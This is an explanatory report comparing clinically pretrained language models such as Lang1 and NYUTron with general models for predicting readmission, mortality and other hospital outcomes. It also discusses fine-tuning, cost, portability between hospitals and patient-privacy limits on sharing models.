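After fine-tuning, Lang1-1B had a higher AUROC on every task than the best model without fine-tuning. Its lead was 0.017 for death in hospital and 0.237 for insurance denial. Its AUROC was also 0.036 to 0.068 higher than those of two fine-tuned general models, Llama 3.2 1B and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

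### Why the notes alone did not teach prediction

Jiang and colleagues saved checkpoints of Lang1 during pretraining and tested them without fine-tuning. The models improved steadily at answering questions about a passage from a science text or a PubMed abstract. On ReMedE, they scored near or below chance throughout, even though half their training text came from the same hospital as the test patients.

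Jiang and colleagues suggest that predicting the next token in unlabelled text does not teach a model how notes relate to outcomes. Part of the explanation is that a discharge note ends when the patient goes home. A later readmission is recorded in another note, and a refused claim may appear only in the billing system. A model can therefore become very good at predicting how a discharge note continues without learning which patients come back.

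Pretraining still helped the model learn more from the same number of labelled notes. Suppose a certain phrase for heart failure appears in 1% of notes, or about 10 in a set of 1,000 labelled notes. With a readmission rate of 11%, about one of those 10 patients would be readmitted even if heart failure made no difference, so there is too little data to learn whether the phrase signals a higher risk. But suppose doctors use ten such phrases, each in different notes, and pretraining has already led the model to give them similar embeddings. Fine-tuning can then learn from 100 notes about heart failure instead of 10 for each phrase.

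The results fit this account. With few labelled notes, Lang1-1B clearly outperformed Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, although both had trained on far more text in total. With all 362,259 labelled readmission notes, starting from the pretrained model instead of random weights still raised AUROC by 0.070. Pretraining had also helped NYUTron, which needed about 10,000 labelled notes to reach an AUROC of 0.75, while the same kind of network without pretraining needed 100,000.

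For a fixed total number of training tokens, AUROC was higher when more of them were used for fine-tuning. The team concludes that computing power is better used for fine-tuning than for pretraining. But a hospital soon runs out of labels. All the labelled readmission notes came to 742 million tokens, about 0.2% of the number used to pretrain Lang1-1B, and took the hospital more than eight years to accumulate.

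Fine-tuning on one task often improved predictions on others. Fine-tuning Lang1-1B on readmission improved its predictions on all four other tasks. Training it to predict deaths also helped it predict length of stay, but not the reverse. The team's doctors point out that patients who die tend to have either very short or very long stays, while a long stay is a much weaker sign of whether a patient will die.

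### Weaknesses in the comparison with general models

Lang1-1B beat a model 70 times its size, but the two were fine-tuned differently. The team adjusted every weight in Lang1-1B. The 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in memory for full fine-tuning, so the team used LoRA at rank 8 on only two of the weight matrices in each layer. From the model's dimensions, that is about 16 million trained parameters, or 0.02% of its weights. In the skin-image tests described earlier, raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 32 changed which method won. The team reports no results at a higher rank for the 70B model, so its result is a lower limit on what a large general model could do with these labels.

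DeepSeek R1, the largest comparison model, was not fine-tuned. Its weaker performance shows that fine-tuning on labelled data matters, but not whether clinical pretraining does.

The test of GPT-4o was even rougher. The team couldn't get probabilities from the version available to them, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. This gives only 11 possible scores, so many patients tie. To save money, the team used 1,000 notes for most tasks. At the hospital's death rate, about 18 of those patients would have died, too few for a precise AUROC.

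Llama 3.2 1B is the fairest comparison for Lang1-1B because it is about the same size and was fully fine-tuned. It was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as Lang1-1B, but did worse on every task. This is good evidence that including clinical notes in pretraining helps a small model, but it does not show that they would help a large one as much. All the general models in the study also date from January 2025 or earlier.

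The team also cut each note to 512 tokens (about 400 words) for fine-tuning, to match NYUTron. The average readmission note has about 1,000 words, so general models that can handle much longer inputs were not given the rest.

The test and pretraining notes came from the same hospital system, NYU Langone. The test notes were written later, so Lang1 cannot have memorised them, but some patients appear in both sets. Removing those patients raised Lang1-1B's AUROC for readmission from 0.765 to 0.770, perhaps because returning patients are older and harder to predict. Memorisation of patients therefore does not explain the result, but familiarity with NYU Langone's templates and abbreviations could explain part of it.

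On MIMIC-III, a dataset from a Boston hospital, Lang1-1B fine-tuned on NYU Langone's labels did almost as well as when fine-tuned on MIMIC's own, scoring 0.004 to 0.018 lower across readmission, death and length of stay. With the same fine-tuning data, Lang1-1B beat Llama 3.2 1B by 0.006 to 0.096, so at least some of what it learned from New York notes was useful in Boston. However, the tests for death and length of stay are small. They draw on 5,658 notes in total, a tenth of them for testing, so the mortality result depends on about 60 deaths.

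### The cost of training Lang1

Training Lang1-1B took about 30 days on 64 H100 accelerators. Jiang and colleagues estimate the cost at about $180,000, which they compare with a routine upgrade of a large health system's computers. At the late November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour used earlier, those roughly 46,000 accelerator-hours would cost about $136,000. Neither figure includes staff, failed runs or the work of preparing 180 million documents.

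Another hospital might be able to train a model like Lang1 in far fewer accelerator-hours. Lang1's training run needed about 2 × 10²¹ operations, by the formula C = 6ND. The German team that adapted Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model of similar size, performed about 25 times as many operations per accelerator-hour. The Lang1 paper does not explain the difference.

Few hospitals have 80 billion tokens of notes, so a smaller hospital would have to start from somebody else's model. When computing power is limited, the NYUTron study recommends fine-tuning an existing model locally, preferably one pretrained on clinical text.

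### Coded records written out as text

In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, a study from Berlin, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about general models. They used EHRSHOT, a benchmark of coded records from 6,739 patients at Stanford's hospitals. They replaced every code with its description in words, listed the most recent entry for each code, and gave the list to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general embedding model. A logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, then made the prediction from the frozen embedding.

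The specialised model, CLMBR-T-Base, has 141 million parameters. It was trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next code, as a language model predicts the next token. The team also tested decision trees that used counts of codes, test values and the time since each event. The table gives average AUROC over 15 tasks in four groups.

| Tasks | Qwen3 (general) | CLMBR-T-Base (Stanford records) | Decision trees on counts |
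|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay, readmission, transfer to intensive care | 0.797 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Abnormal laboratory results | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| New diagnoses | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.758 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.686 |
| Average of the four groups | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.777 |

The general model matched the specialised one without any private medical data. It was significantly better on three tasks and significantly worse on two, with no significant difference on ten. With only eight examples of each outcome for training, it was better on four tasks and worse on one, according to corrected figures from Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*.

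Both pretrained models scored slightly lower on average than the decision trees, which had no pretraining, but the trees lost this advantage when labels were scarce. A hospital with thousands of labelled records may therefore gain little from either kind of foundation model if it uses only coded data. The Lang1 study's main comparisons did not include a decision-tree baseline of this kind.

Writing out the codes removes much of the gap between clinical data and web text, which makes the tie less surprising. A note might contain "HTN", while the code's description would be something like "essential hypertension", a phrase found on many health websites. Qwen3 therefore didn't have to interpret shorthand, whereas Lang1's tests used the notes themselves, where theory and the abbreviation counts both predict that general models will do worse. The two studies are compatible if general models are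 weaker in clinical language than in medical knowledge.

Qwen3 has 57 times as many parameters as CLMBR-T-Base, and Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that differences in size, design and training data make it hard to say what caused the tie. A smaller version of Qwen3, with 600 million parameters, averaged only 0.727, despite being four times the size of CLMBR-T-Base. On the tasks in the first row of the table, which are the closest to Lang1's, CLMBR-T-Base was ahead by 0.027 on average, although none of the individual differences was significant.

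The two studies do agree that prompting a general model is a poor way to get predictions. When the team asked a related model, Qwen3-8B, for a yes or no answer without any examples, it averaged 0.611. A logistic regression on frozen embeddings, trained on 128 examples of each outcome, reached 0.733. Fine-tuning with LoRA on the same examples did slightly worse, at 0.717 for the embedding model and 0.719 for Qwen3-8B, so fine-tuning does not always help when there are few labels.

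The general model took almost 22 hours to process the benchmark, more than 200 times as long as CLMBR-T-Base, which took six minutes. This could make the general model impractical for a hospital that updates its predictions for every patient each day.

### DINOv2 and Llama 2 embeddings in resource-limited settings

Frozen embeddings may also suit hospitals that cannot afford accelerators, because a small classifier can learn from stored embeddings on an ordinary computer. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Low-Resource Settings*, tested this with DINOv2 for images and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for text, on a machine with two processor cores and no accelerator. They also tested CLIP, which handles both. For comparison, they fine-tuned two older general models, ViT on the original images and BERT on the original text.

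The three datasets were 16,266 retinal photographs from Brazil, labelled for diabetic eye disease; 10,015 photographs of seven types of skin lesion; and satellite images of Colombian towns, labelled by whether dengue cases were above the median. The table gives the higher of the F1 scores from two ways of combining image and text.

| Dataset | DINOv2 and Llama 2, frozen | CLIP, frozen | ViT and BERT, fine-tuned |
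|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 0.944 | 0.886 | 0.760 |
| Skin lesions | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.617 |
| Dengue | 0.758 | 0.733 | 0.570 |

The embeddings performed better on all three, and training with them was hundreds of times faster. One pass through the retina data took under 2 seconds with stored embeddings and about 540 seconds with the original data. These times exclude computing the embeddings, which is slow for a model of Llama 2's size on two processor cores.

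The comparison probably favours the frozen models. The team trained with PyTorch's default learning rate of 0.001, which is 20 to 50 times higher than the rates usually recommended for fine-tuning BERT and can erase what a pretrained model has learned. Something like this seems to have happened on dengue, where the fine-tuned models reached 57% accuracy on two classes of roughly equal size, little better than chance. The team also reported each model's best score on the test images over 30 passes, which makes every score somewhat too high.

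Llama 2 did not have to process clinical notes either. Where a dataset had no text, the team created it by filling templates with facts about the patient and image. The paper gives no scores for images alone, so it does not show how much of the result came from DINOv2.

In its discussion of limitations, the paper warns that technical medical images and text may be under-represented in the training corpora of DINOv2 and Llama 2, so the embeddings may lack features that a medical task needs. It suggests using task-specific models or further self-supervised training, which would require more computing. The study did not test this warning because it included no encoder trained on medical data. The good scores do not refute the warning, since a medical encoder might have scored higher.

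The closest thing to evidence in the paper is a measurement of CLIP's embeddings, which varied 20 to 120 times less for retina and skin photographs than for everyday pictures. Restrepo and colleagues treat this closeness between embeddings as a weakness that medical data makes worse, but retinas do look more alike than pictures of food and street scenes, and a classifier can separate points that are close together if they differ in a consistent direction. Shifting the image and text embeddings towards each other raised the best F1 scores by 0.005 to about 0.05, though the team chose the size of the shift by looking at the test results.

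### Local patients, portability and privacy

Governments have begun to fund models for their own populations. In July 2026, Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, announced the Singapore Medical Foundation AI Model initiative (SIMFONI). SIMFONI will adapt existing foundation models by training them on local clinical data and guidelines, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches national AI medical model initiative using local clinical data* (2026). The first tools are for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol in primary care, and for eye diseases such as glaucoma. Singapore plans to eventually build the technology into its national medical records system.

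The consortium that runs SIMFONI argues that most models used in healthcare were trained on data from Western populations, which makes them less accurate in Singapore. Adding American hospital records to a corpus would not close this gap, which is separate from the one between web text and clinical notes. The announcement included no test results. A useful first test would compare the adapted models with their base models on Singaporean patients, after fine-tuning both on the same local labels.

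A locally trained model may not work elsewhere. This is especially true of models that use coded records, because they can process only the codes they were trained on. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested both models on the UK Biobank, a collection of health data on British volunteers, they could translate only 16% of its codes into ones that CLMBR-T-Base could use. The general model used the descriptions of all the codes and averaged 0.751, compared with 0.736 for CLMBR-T-Base. It scored 0.743 when limited to the codes that CLMBR-T-Base could use, so about half of its lead came from the extra codes.

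A model trained at one hospital sometimes cannot be used directly on another hospital's data. In *FoMoH*, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) tested models of coded records on data from 5 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. They wanted to include Stanford's version of the MOTOR model but could not evaluate it directly because the two hospitals' data represented units of measurement differently.

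Models that read notes transfer better between hospitals, since doctors at different hospitals share much of their language, but they still benefit from labelled data from the hospital where they are used. In the NYUTron study by Jiang and colleagues, the model fine-tuned on a hospital's own notes did better in both Manhattan and Brooklyn than the model fine-tuned on the other hospital's notes, although both hospitals belong to the same system. Performance also declines over time. NYUTron's AUROC for readmission was 0.841 on notes from the same years as its training data and 0.802 on later notes, and Lang1-1B also did worse the further its test notes were from the training period. A hospital that trains its own model therefore has to keep testing and updating it.

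Patient privacy makes it harder for hospitals to share their models and data. NYU Langone cannot publish the notes used to train Lang1, so outsiders cannot repeat the training or check the ReMedE scores. The team plans to let trusted researchers submit models for testing without seeing any patient data. That would allow fair comparisons with newer general models, but it would not give smaller hospitals a model to start from. Releasing Lang1's weights would, but it could expose patient details that the model has memorised. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* trained its models on MIMIC notes from which identifying details had already been removed, and researchers can download the models on the same terms as the notes.
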